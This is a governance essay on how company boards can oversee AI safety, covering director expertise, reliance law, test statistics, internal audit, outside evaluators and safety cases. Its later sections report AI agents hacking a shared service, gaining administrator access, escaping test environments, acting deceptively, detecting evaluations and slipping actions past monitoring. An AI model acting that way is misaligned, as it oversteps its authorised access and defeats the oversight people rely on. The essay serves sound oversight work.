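Judging experts' claims is the difficult part. A director who cannot do it at all ends up voting according to which experts she trusts. But a board made up entirely of people who could find the flaws in a safety evaluation would probably know too little about law, finance and customers. A sensible compromise is for every director to learn to ask basic questions about a test and recognise an evasive answer. A frontier developer also needs at least one director who can read the full evaluation and find what is missing. The pharmacy chain can instead hire an adviser to do this a few times a year.

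An engineer who tells the board that a model is "safe enough" has estimated a risk and also accepted it on the board's behalf. Directors can ask for the estimate first, with a range, and hear the engineer's recommendation afterwards. They should also ask for the estimate in units they can picture, such as dangerous answers per day. If a model gives two dangerous answers in every 5,000 and customers ask it 10,000 questions a day, it will give them about four dangerous answers a day.

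### What Delaware directors may leave to experts

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on expert advice. Until 1987, the only outside experts it named were accountants and appraisers, as Uebler (2010) explains in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware’s General Corporation Law*. It now covers any advice that a director reasonably believes is within the adviser's expert competence, which should include advice from a firm that tests AI models.

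Law lecturer Alexandros Rokas writes in *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that Delaware, unlike Australia, does not require directors to make their own inquiry into an expert's report. He also quotes a Delaware ruling that directors may rely on experts in good faith, but not blindly.

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed six ways that shareholders who accuse directors of carelessness can overcome this protection. The examples here are invented.

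- The directors did not actually rely on the expert. They approved the launch on Monday, and the evaluator's report arrived on Tuesday.
- They did not rely in good faith. They knew that the evaluator had tested an older model.
- They could not reasonably have thought the subject was within the expert's competence. A cybersecurity firm assured them that the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon.
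- Nobody chose the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were to blame. They let the head of product hire a friend.
- They overlooked something so obvious that no expert's advice could excuse it. Nobody asked what the agent might do with the internet access it was about to receive.
- The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

Rokas adds that directors do not act in good faith if they accept only favourable advice, or if they rely on advice that an employee's tip has shown them is wrong. When a board hears a safety researcher's warning that contradicts a clean evaluation, it should have someone resolve the contradiction before it relies on the evaluation again, even though the warning does not prove the evaluation wrong.

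Expert advice gives less protection to directors with a personal interest in a decision. Adam Jerney, a former director of a drug company, voted with his colleagues to award themselves bonuses and later cited a pay consultant's advice in his defense. The Court of Chancery made him give up his $3 million bonus with interest and held him liable for further damages. Uebler thinks the court misread the statute, which makes no exception for interested directors. He also argues that honest directors should not have to guarantee an expert's work. Unless the courts adopt his view, a director who owns a large stake in the company's AI supplier should not count on expert advice to protect her when she votes on the contract.

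The statute may not cover advice from an AI system. It protects directors who rely on company records or on information from officers, employees, board committees or "any other person" with suitable expertise, and a chatbot is none of these. In PwC's 2026 survey, 40% of directors said they used AI in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier. A director can use a chatbot to find questions to ask about a safety report, but should put them to the people who wrote it.

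According to Rokas, directors seldom need section 141(e), partly because company charters often excuse carelessness anyway. The section does not protect a director who acted in bad faith.

### What Centro's directors could not hand over

Australian directors must do more of the thinking themselves. The leading example is *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), a Federal Court of Australia case about the property group Centro.

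Centro's main annual report for 2007 classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. It also left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group gave after the financial year ended. The directors had relied on managers and auditors, and a board committee oversaw the accounts. The judge, John Middleton, called the directors intelligent, experienced and conscientious, but still found that all seven had breached their duty of care by approving the accounts.

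Middleton accepted that directors may rely on specialists and need not master accounting standards. But these directors knew about the debts and guarantees, or should have known, and a careful reading would have shown them that the accounts were wrong. The law also requires the board itself to approve the accounts. An experienced auditor testified that non-executive directors would very rarely spot a failure to follow accounting policies, but the court still found against them. The penalties were mild. The court later fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the chief financial officer from managing companies for two years, but imposed no fine or ban on the non-executive directors.

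A New Zealand judge had reached the opposite result in a similar case in 2010. The carpet maker Feltex had misclassified a bank debt while changing to new accounting standards. Its directors had hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to guide the change and review the half-year accounts. The judge thought it utterly unrealistic to expect the directors to apply the complex standards themselves. Without rejecting this reasoning, Middleton distinguished mastering the standards from comparing the accounts with what the directors already knew.

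Centro applies to AI only by analogy, partly because Middleton said the case did not concern data outside the directors' own knowledge. The analogy is closest when directors already know something that contradicts a board paper. Suppose managers tell the board in June that agents escaped from a test environment. In September they ask it to approve a release, and their paper reports no containment failures. A director does not need to understand how the agents escaped to ask why the paper omits the escape. If the paper contains a statistical error that only a specialist would notice, the board is more like Feltex's directors.

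Company law gives boards the task of approving accounts, but not AI models. Once a board has reserved the decision to approve models for itself, though, its members will find it harder to argue that they could leave others to read the relevant documents.

Australian statute protects directors who rely on advice, but it also requires them to assess that advice independently. Mondaq's *Crown directors dealt a winning hand as ASIC backs off* explains that they may not simply adopt an adviser's view, or give the adviser incomplete information to get the answer they want. If directors know that customers will use an agent with internet access but let an evaluator test it without, they can hardly rely on a report that finds no problems.

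### What 300 clean tests can and cannot rule out

Suppose managers report that an agent completed 300 test tasks without a single failure. Let p be the true probability that it fails a task. If the tests are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

An agent that fails one task in 100 would pass all 300 test tasks about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Agents with higher failure rates are even less likely to pass them all, so a perfect result rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. At 100,000 tasks a day, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 failures a day.

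Directors can do this calculation in their heads by dividing 3 by the number of clean tests. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit falls to 0.1%, or 100 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, the company would need about 300,000 clean tests.

The 1,000 failures are not a forecast, because the agent may never fail and the board may have other reasons to trust it, such as a year of good results from a similar version. The chance that the failure rate is below 1% also depends on what the board knew before the test, so "95% confidence" does not mean that this chance is 95%.

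The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If 5% of real customers try to trick the agent and none of the testers did, the 300 results are no evidence about those customers' 5,000 tasks a day. If half of those tricks work, the agent fails 2,500 times a day, well above the calculated limit.

Other faults in the test raise the limit. If staff repeated the same 30 tasks ten times each, the agent may have behaved almost identically every time. The results would then be little more informative than 30 tests, and the limit would be about 10%. If whoever checks the results misses half the failures, the limit doubles to about 2%. And if staff ran the whole test ten times and reported only a run with no failures, an agent with a 1% failure rate would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one such run.

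For some systems, 300,000 tests would take years or cost too much. The board could then ask for evidence that a failure would do little harm, for example that the payment system refuses large transfers whatever the agent requests. It could also limit the agent to 1,000 tasks a day at first, which would reduce the 1,000 possible failures to 10.

### Questions any director can ask

The weaknesses in a test suggest questions that require no technical training. The answers below are invented.

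| Question | A good answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you not test? | "Questions in Spanish, and customers who try to trick it. We will block both until we have." | "The testing was comprehensive." |
| Who disagreed? | "Two of the nine reviewers. Their objections are on page 4, and you can call either of them." | "The team is fully aligned." |
| What result would have stopped the launch? | "More than one serious failure in 3,000 tasks. We wrote that down before we started." | "We would have looked at the whole picture." |
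| Could the system tell it was being tested? | "Possibly. It mentioned a test in 4% of runs, so we also checked how it behaved with real customers." | "It's only software." |
| How many times did you run the test? | "Four. It failed three times, and this is what we changed." | "It passed." |

The question about recognising tests matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with customers. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests. The best models did much better than chance, but not as well as people. Newer models may now do as well as people.

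Managers will eventually learn what a good answer sounds like, so directors should ask for evidence that is hard to produce after the fact. The condition for stopping a launch should be in a document dated before the first test. A director can also ask the head of product and the head of safety the same question separately, then ask about any difference between their answers.

Directors can also keep a list of managers' predictions and their outcomes. If managers have told the board ten times that they were 90% sure a system would meet its safety target, and it did so only five times, directors should give less weight to the eleventh assurance. They can make this comparison without knowing anything about the systems. However, a useful record takes a few years to build, and accurate predictions about minor failures are only weak evidence that managers can predict rare disasters.

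### What surveys show about boards' knowledge

Surveys mostly cover what boards do about AI or how directors rate themselves. Sandlin and colleagues also report that, in the National Association of Corporate Directors' 2025 survey, only 23% of boards had assessed how AI might disrupt their company and only 11% had approved an annual budget for AI projects. A board could do both without being able to question a safety test.

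The Corporate Governance Institute's *The board's role in AI governance* (2026) reports that "up to 79%" of directors have minimal or no technical knowledge of AI. It attributes this much-quoted figure to a 2024 analysis by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, but the figure is hard to interpret without the sample size or the wording of the question, which the report does not give. It also cites Deloitte's finding that 40% of companies were thinking differently about their boards' membership in 2025 because of AI, which could mean anything from a brief conversation to appointing a new director.

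Deloitte's *Navigating uncertainty* reports interviews with nine directors who together sit on more than 25 boards. One said that how a company manages AI depends on who is in the boardroom and whether anyone pushes the subject. Another said it was almost impossible to stay as up to date as they would like. Nine interviews can't show how common these worries are among directors.

None of these sources reports a test of what directors understand. Self-ratings are a poor substitute, because a director who has never heard that a system can pass 300 tests and still fail in use does not know that she is missing anything. A researcher could learn more by showing directors a result of 300 passed tests and asking how many failures a day are still possible.

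### Whether expert directors make a difference

MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) has linked directors' knowledge to financial performance. In *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* (2019), Weill, Apel and colleagues studied US-listed companies with revenue above $1 billion and classified 24% of their boards as digitally savvy. Companies with these boards had faster revenue growth and higher returns on assets than the rest, but the difference was significant only when a board had at least three digitally savvy directors. In 2025, CISR reported that companies whose boards understood AI outperformed their peers by 10.9 percentage points in return on equity.

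These studies compare companies that differ in many other ways. A profitable company can attract sought-after directors, and one that is already good at software may find them more easily. Return on equity is also a poor measure of safety, because a developer that skips tests may earn more for years before anything goes wrong.

Research on financial experts suggests that the kind of expertise matters. In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) examined share prices around the appointment of 702 outside directors. Prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts to the audit committee, but not when the new members had other financial experience. Investors seem to have valued people who could check the accounts themselves, though share prices do not show whether the accounts improved. For a board overseeing AI,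 the equivalent is someone who has evaluated models. A former executive who sold software may never have done that.

Appointing an AI expert may lead a board to take more risk, judging by the experience of banks. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), by Minton, Taillard and Williamson, found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and performed worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and accepted them because they expected shareholders to gain.

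The study most closely related to safety is about hacking. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year, mainly when the committee was new. Companies may set up a committee because hackers already target them, or the committee may uncover breaches that other companies miss, so the finding doesn't show that committees cause breaches. A study of AI incidents would have the same problem, because a company whose board improves reporting will at first seem more dangerous.

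No published study appears to have tested whether directors' knowledge of AI reduces the harm AI does, so the case for expert directors depends mainly on reasoning about what boards need to do.

### Private meetings, training, advisers and expert directors

With so little evidence, a board should start with private meetings with the head of safety, because they take little time or money. An independent director could hold one every quarter without the chief executive. The meetings should be routine, so that nobody has to explain why they asked for one. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns during the crisis than banks where that officer reported to the chief executive. This result is encouraging, though careful banks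 may simply have been more likely to choose that arrangement.

A safety lead depends on the chief executive for pay and promotion, so any decision to dismiss the person or cut their pay should require the board's approval. Safety leads also have interests of their own. One who wants a bigger budget may exaggerate a danger, so the board should test that claim as it would test a product manager's.

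Training is useful if directors practise making decisions. Sandlin and colleagues describe a company where outside experts led directors through a simulated lawsuit over AI discrimination, and the exercise revealed gaps in the board's procedures. Another board watched demonstrations of three AI applications, including a competitor's. The demonstrations created urgency about adopting AI, which could make directors less inclined to look for faults.

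One director interviewed by Deloitte asks every board member to bring something they have learned about AI to each meeting, so that they don't assume managers know everything. A board could also practise by reviewing old release papers after an outside expert has added a serious flaw to one of them. If no director finds the flaw, they will have learned more about their abilities than they would from a certificate. Knowing how to calculate the risk that could remain after a test finds no failures will stay useful, whereas lessons about how a particular model works quickly go out of date.

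An adviser can provide technical expertise without joining the board. The board can hire a specialist in biological weapons for one decision and a specialist in network security for the next, a range of expertise no single director could match. It should choose the adviser itself and ask what work the person has done for the company or its rivals. But an adviser sees only the questions the board sends, and has no vote. Managers may also find it easier to exclude an adviser than a director from a difficult meeting.

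An expert director attends every meeting and can notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Such people are scarce, and each takes a seat that could go to someone else. Another of Deloitte's interviewees warned against appointing "a one-trick pony" who contributes nothing outside AI. That is good advice for the pharmacy chain, but a frontier developer sells little except AI, so one director with a narrow but deep knowledge of safety testing seems worth the seat. Expertise has a legal drawback for the director, because, as Rokas explains, one who knows from her own expertise that advice is wrong cannot claim to have relied on it in good faith, although her colleagues might.

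The pharmacy chain can probably manage with private meetings, practical training and an adviser on call. A frontier developer needs all of these and at least two directors who are technical experts, so that the board still has one if another resigns or has a conflict of interest.

### When the other directors defer to the expert

A single expert could make the board worse if everyone else stops asking questions. Suppose eight lay directors read a safety paper with a serious flaw, and each has a 20% chance of noticing it. If they do so independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

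1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83.

Now replace one of them with an expert who has a 70% chance. If the other seven keep reading as carefully as before, the board's chance rises to

1 − 0.3 × 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.94.

But if the other directors leave the paper to her, the chance that someone notices the flaw falls to 70%, lower than before she joined. The board is better off with the expert only if each of the others still has at least about an 8% chance of noticing it.

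The 83% is probably too high for lay directors, because people who read the same paper tend to miss the same things. If the eight always noticed or missed a flaw together, their chance would be only 20%, and the expert would be a great improvement even if everyone deferred to her. Real boards are somewhere in between, so the objection is more a reason to run meetings differently than to avoid experts.

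The chair can have each director send in one written question before the meeting and ask the expert to speak last. A different pair of lay directors could also lead the discussion of each release paper. This takes longer and will produce some naive questions, but a manager who cannot answer a naive question about a safety test may not understand the test well.

### Experts who share the industry's assumptions

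Many of the people who can evaluate advanced AI models have worked for the companies that build them. Some still own shares in those companies or hope to work there again. Even an expert with no financial interest may have absorbed common industry beliefs, for example that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually enough for someone to notice, or that a rival will release an equivalent model anyway. If the expert director and the managers share such a belief, they are unlikely to mention it to the rest of the board.

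Insiders do not all think alike. Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, joined its safety committee while publicly doubting that the industry was on track. But a board cannot assume its own expert will be as independent. It can ask her to write down the two or three assumptions that would change her advice if false, then have someone who rejects them respond in writing.

The board could also appoint a director from a field with long experience of rare disasters, such as aviation or nuclear power. This person may know little about AI and may ask for more certainty than anyone can yet provide. But someone who has investigated air accidents will know how a series of small, tolerated faults can lead to a crash, and will be less persuaded by the claim that everyone in the industry works this way.

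A board with only one seat to fill should look at who already advises it. If nobody who reports to the directors can read an evaluation, they need a machine-learning researcher first. If all their advisers come from AI companies, an accident investigator would probably add more than a researcher.

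## Internal audit, outside evaluators and safety cases

Even directors who know what to ask about a safety test depend on the people who answer. If those people are all managers who want to launch the system, the board mostly learns how well they prepared for its questions. The board also needs assurance, which means evidence from people who do not run the controls about whether those controls work.

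Directors who hear only from management get no chance to disagree with its judgment about what counts as a security incident, even when managers do not lie. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them publicly. In one case, according to Reuters, OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity did not amount to a security incident, which may be a fair judgment.

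### The three lines

Most listed companies divide risk management into three "lines", a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors and described in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). The first line runs the system and is responsible for its risks. The second, such as a risk or safety team, advises, monitors and challenges the first. The third, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee. Outside auditors and regulators are separate from all three.

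The second line still works for the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is roughly a second line, since it recommends safeguards that the company's leadership can reject. People use "internal audit" loosely for any check by a company's own staff. A team that reviews other engineers' work and reports to the head of engineering is not a third line, though it may be useful.

### One claim, checked three times

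In a hypothetical example, a retailer's managers tell the board that staff can stop all 400 of the company's AI agents within five minutes.

The engineers who run the agents have held ten drills in stopping them, and the slowest took four minutes. The drills are evidence from the people who know the systems best, but those engineers chose which agents to stop and warned everyone first.

The risk team asks when the clock started and learns that the engineers timed each drill from the moment someone pressed the button. It also learns that after an agent is stopped, the bank still pays the refunds waiting in the queue. The team redefines a stop to mean that no money leaves the company more than five minutes after the first wrong refund. By that definition, the slowest drill took 11 minutes. The engineers make repairs and repeat the drills until all ten meet the limit.

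The internal auditors focus on the word "every". They compare the list of agents with the accounts that can reach the payment system, and find 12 unlisted agents. Then they pick 60 of the 400 at random and have staff stop them without notice, some at night. Even if all 60 stop in time, the auditors can be 95% confident only that no more than about 18 of the 400 would fail to. They can tell the board that the evidence supports "nearly all". To support "every", the retailer would have to test all the agents, or change the design so that each agent loses its access unless a central system keeps renewing it.

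Directors could monitor compliance with OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing risky activity in the same way. According to Help Net Security, the 30 minutes start only with the alert, which the company aims to issue within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after a concern surfaces without anyone breaking the rule. The first line can report how quickly alerts arrive, and the second can check that the rule covers all the training runs it should. An internal auditor would sample past alerts and check whether anyone paused the activity, a test the September 20 training run would have failed.

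### Schuett's case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, notes that directors depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report, and might warn, for instance, that its method is flawed. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though he had only public information.

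He expects auditors to find weak practices that would otherwise go unnoticed. The people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, so they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. Auditors could sit in on the discussion and challenge the interpretation. They could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework, since a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could also hear from employees who are afraid to go to their managers. Because auditors belong to the company, an employee could discuss a sensitive danger with them without leaking it.

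Schuett concedes that auditors can slow development. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could also serve the developer's own interests. He accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. He also accepts that the value of an audit depends entirely on the auditors' ability, and few people know both auditing and AI.

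The evidence for his argument comes from other industries, where studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That association may exist because companies that care about controls also pay for good auditors. The most serious limit seems to be capture by management, because a board that trusts a captured audit team will ask fewer questions than a board with no audit team. Lack of AI knowledge matters less for some jobs, such as finding the retailer's 12 unlisted agents, which took patience and a list of accounts.

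### Setting up an audit team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices in implementing Schuett's proposal, starting with what the auditors should examine.

| Level | A question for the auditors | How fast the answer goes out of date | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do its filters reliably block dangerous requests? | Fast | High |
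| The systems around it | Does the monitoring record what agents do, and does anyone respond? | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Do serious warnings reach people who can stop a release? | Slowly | Low |

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, and a new way around the filters can overturn the result. Gomez and colleagues think the other two levels offer broader and more lasting coverage as risks come to depend on a company's controls. The Hugging Face incident fits their view because it involved a shared software service that agents could misuse and early signals that did not reach the right people. An audit in June might have caught either problem, but only if someone had thought to check for it.

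The team could consist of employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, where a head of audit on the staff brings in specialists and decides how much each specialist may see. Using only an outside firm may look more independent, but it increases the risk of leaks.

Deciding how often to audit is harder at an AI developer than at a bank. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would happen about once every three releases. They favour auditing different subjects at different intervals. A board might have auditors review its own safety committee once a year and the monitoring of agents every quarter.

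Auditors who see only policies and organisation charts can confirm that a rule exists, but they need incident records, system logs and interviews to learn whether anyone follows it. Gomez and colleagues suggest protecting secrets with tiered access, time limits and secure rooms where auditors can read material but not take it away. Nobody has yet compared these design options at a working AI developer.

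### Which question each outside check answers

Companies also bring in outsiders for work their internal audit teams cannot do. A company may call any of the following an "independent assessment" in a press release.

| Check | Question it answers for the board | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of controls | Do the safeguards exist, and do they work as managers claim? | Whether they are the right safeguards |
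| Test of a model | What can this model do, and how does it behave under test? | How the company will use and monitor it |
| Incident investigation | What happened, and why? | What might go wrong next time |
| Embedded evaluator | What is happening inside the company now? | Anything the evaluator may not see or has no time to examine |

Testing a model takes time as well as skill, so a board that sees only early results may underestimate the risks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI, a US government testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. After more work, its testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

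Tests of this kind cannot answer some questions. On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that if a future model misbehaved much less, it might have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testers do not normally have before a release. OpenAI later reported that, on the same day, agents gained administrator access to a shared service inside the company, which directors could not have learned from any test of the model.

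### The METR and Redwood inquiry

The inquiry into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face is the best public example of an outside investigation at an AI developer. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. The resulting analysis is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, rather than the two days originally planned. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 records, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. They also received the messages themselves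 and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

They then checked whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking in their records for the agent that had written each one. From the matches, they concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Whenever managers have selected the evidence, directors can ask for the same check, which would start from a separate record and test how much of it the managers' file explains.

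The researchers had limited access and could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained enough control that they could feasibly have edited it. Wijk and colleagues think tampering was unlikely but cannot rule it out. Because the records were so long, they had AI agents do much of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another described a plainly deceptive act too charitably. The researchers' disclosure of these problems is a good reason to trust them, but the problems are still a reason to treat the details with some caution.

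The agreed scope left out more than the gaps did. It covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs and the origins of the behaviour in training. The Decoder reports that METR considers those origins a central question for such inquiries. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, so they cannot vouch for it.

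OpenAI received a private version of the report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. It allowed only 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI could also remove anything that was not already public, but the researchers could still state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They say it had not, except where the report notes a removal.

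OpenAI (2026) said in July that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. It is unclear whether the committee's members received the private version. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Outsiders therefore checked what the agents did, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was still reviewing for itself how it had handled the earlier signals.

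### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company before anything has gone wrong, with some of the access an employee would have, whereas an investigator arrives afterward. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a related approach that METR tried early in 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessing the risk from agents that the companies used internally.

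In a closer trial at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors the company's own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from the more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. A director who had heard that OpenAI monitored its agents would have learned from this trial that some of the traffic fell outside the system, which testing the model alone could not have revealed.

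OpenAI was expanding the system during the trial, so the figures were soon out of date. The public also learned less than it did from the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the researchers published a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. This protects secrets, but an engineer may be less frank with an outsider when a colleague is listening.

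UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that in September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and Sam Altman promised such evaluators access similar to that of OpenAI's employees. The most concrete step since then appears to be Apollo Research's four-month placement at OpenAI. By December, there had been a short trial, one longer placement and several promises. The White House accord's timetable calls for companies to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but an auditor who visits occasionally would satisfy it.

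### How to read a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the argument in a safety case should be structured, defensible and specific to its context. Other safety-critical industries used safety cases first. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development too, so a developer would have to explain why both training and releasing a model are safe enough.

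A director doesn't have to follow every technical step. Suppose a developer wants to train a model by having its agents write and run software, and presents the following safety case.

| Part | What the document says | What a director could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No agent can reach the internet during this run | What harm could an agent do without the internet? |
| Evidence | Our existing models spent two weeks trying to get out and failed | How many times did they succeed before you made repairs? |
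| Assumption | The new model will be no better at escaping than they are | When will that stop being true? |
| What would defeat it | One unexplained outside connection | Who is watching for it, and does the run then stop by itself? |

The assumption is the weakest part, because training is meant to make the model more capable. Attempts by older models are good evidence for the first weeks of the run but become poor evidence by the last weeks. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack its own barriers, so the same concern applies there. A board could require the case to expire once the new model outperforms the attacking models on a hacking test. If the authors cannot name any result that would defeat their case, the board should send it back.

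Many safety cases rely on several safeguards, on the theory that if one fails, another will hold. Suppose an agent gets past the barriers in 5% of runs, and the monitoring misses 10% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of runs, or 1 in 200. But if any agent able to escape can also switch off the monitoring, the figure is 5%, or 1 in 20. The second possibility is plausible, since the evaluators at OpenAI found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. Directors can ask which single failure would disable two safeguards.

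### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training runs in September 2026 and was using them by November. These are written arguments that other people can check. The company also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers.

Much depends on who checks the safety case. OpenAI says its decisions on whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. That wording would let managers approve some cases that neither body has read. A team that has already spent weeks and a great deal of computing power on a run will also want to find the case adequate.

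The board cannot read the safety case for every research job. It could read the full case for each model that is substantially more capable than the last, and have internal auditors sample the others. The auditors should report how many cases reviewers have rejected. If reviewers have rejected none out of several hundred, either the teams are unusually careful or the reviewers are not reading closely.

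### What the law will require

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. As Gomez and colleagues explain, the results of assurance work under the EU's code of practice must go to the board or an equivalent body. Each company decides who does the work.

A yearly audit required by law should make it harder for managers to avoid scrutiny altogether, but it may come months after a release. Other state rules will not necessarily bring scrutiny sooner. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, concludes that the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. Even when a developer must report an incident, the laws require little more than a summary.

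A board could commission a trial audit in 2027 and use the year to fix any problems the audit reveals. If the board acts on the findings, the second Boeing case gives it little reason to fear that they would become evidence against the directors, though some lawyers may raise that objection.

### Who chooses, pays, limits and dismisses

An evaluator's independence depends mostly on a few practical facts. The table compares the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues with an internal audit team set up the way a cautious board might want.

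| Question | The Hugging Face inquiry | A well-designed internal audit team |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | OpenAI | The audit committee appoints the head of audit |
| Who pays? | Nobody paid a fee, but OpenAI gave free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 | The company, from a budget the committee approves |
| Who sets the limits? | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions with the researchers | The committee approves the plan |
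| Who can end the work? | OpenAI controlled access to its offices and data | Only the committee |
| Does the board see the unedited report? | Unclear | Yes, on the same day as managers |

The researchers refused a fee, but they were not wholly independent, because a company can choose not to invite an evaluator back. Wijk and colleagues write that their work relies on good relationships with companies and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. This affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions.

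A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticizes the terms OpenAI set for the investigation and wants a neutral body, if necessary by law, with the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Such a body would be better, but no law obliged OpenAI to give outsiders access, and the restricted inquiry revealed far more than the public would otherwise have known.

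A board can obtain much of that freedom by contract. It could appoint an evaluator for three years and let only the safety committee end the appointment early. Managers could attach a reply to the report and remove secrets from the public version, but not edit the version that directors read. The committee should also meet the evaluator alone and ask whether anyone has become reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact, which may have made his colleagues reluctant to talk, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

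The retailer has less influence over a supplier, which has usually chosen and paid its own auditor and limited the scope of the audit. The retailer can ask for the full report instead of a certificate, and check which version of the agent the auditor examined. It should still test the stop procedure itself.

### The objection that no accepted standard exists

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed rules that the whole profession accepts. Schuett acknowledges that nothing comparable exists for frontier AI, and that any method may soon be out of date. OpenAI says its governance framework draws on "emerging" standards, including ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. A company could have excellent procedures under such a standard and still build a dangerous model. Without agreed criteria, it could also choose the most lenient auditor, and the public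 might trust a clean report too much.

The objection is strong against an auditor who declares that a model is "safe", but much weaker against one who checks specific claims. An auditor does not need a special AI standard to find out whether the list of agents is complete, whether staff responded to last month's alerts or whether the company followed its own rules before a release. Gomez and colleagues point out that auditors can use established methods for much of this work.

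Until better standards exist, a board should have its auditor write down the criteria before starting the audit and report findings one by one, without an overall grade. Directors can follow up directly on a finding such as "three of 40 alerts received no response within 30 minutes", but if the auditor says only that the controls are "broadly effective", directors first have to ask what the exceptions were.
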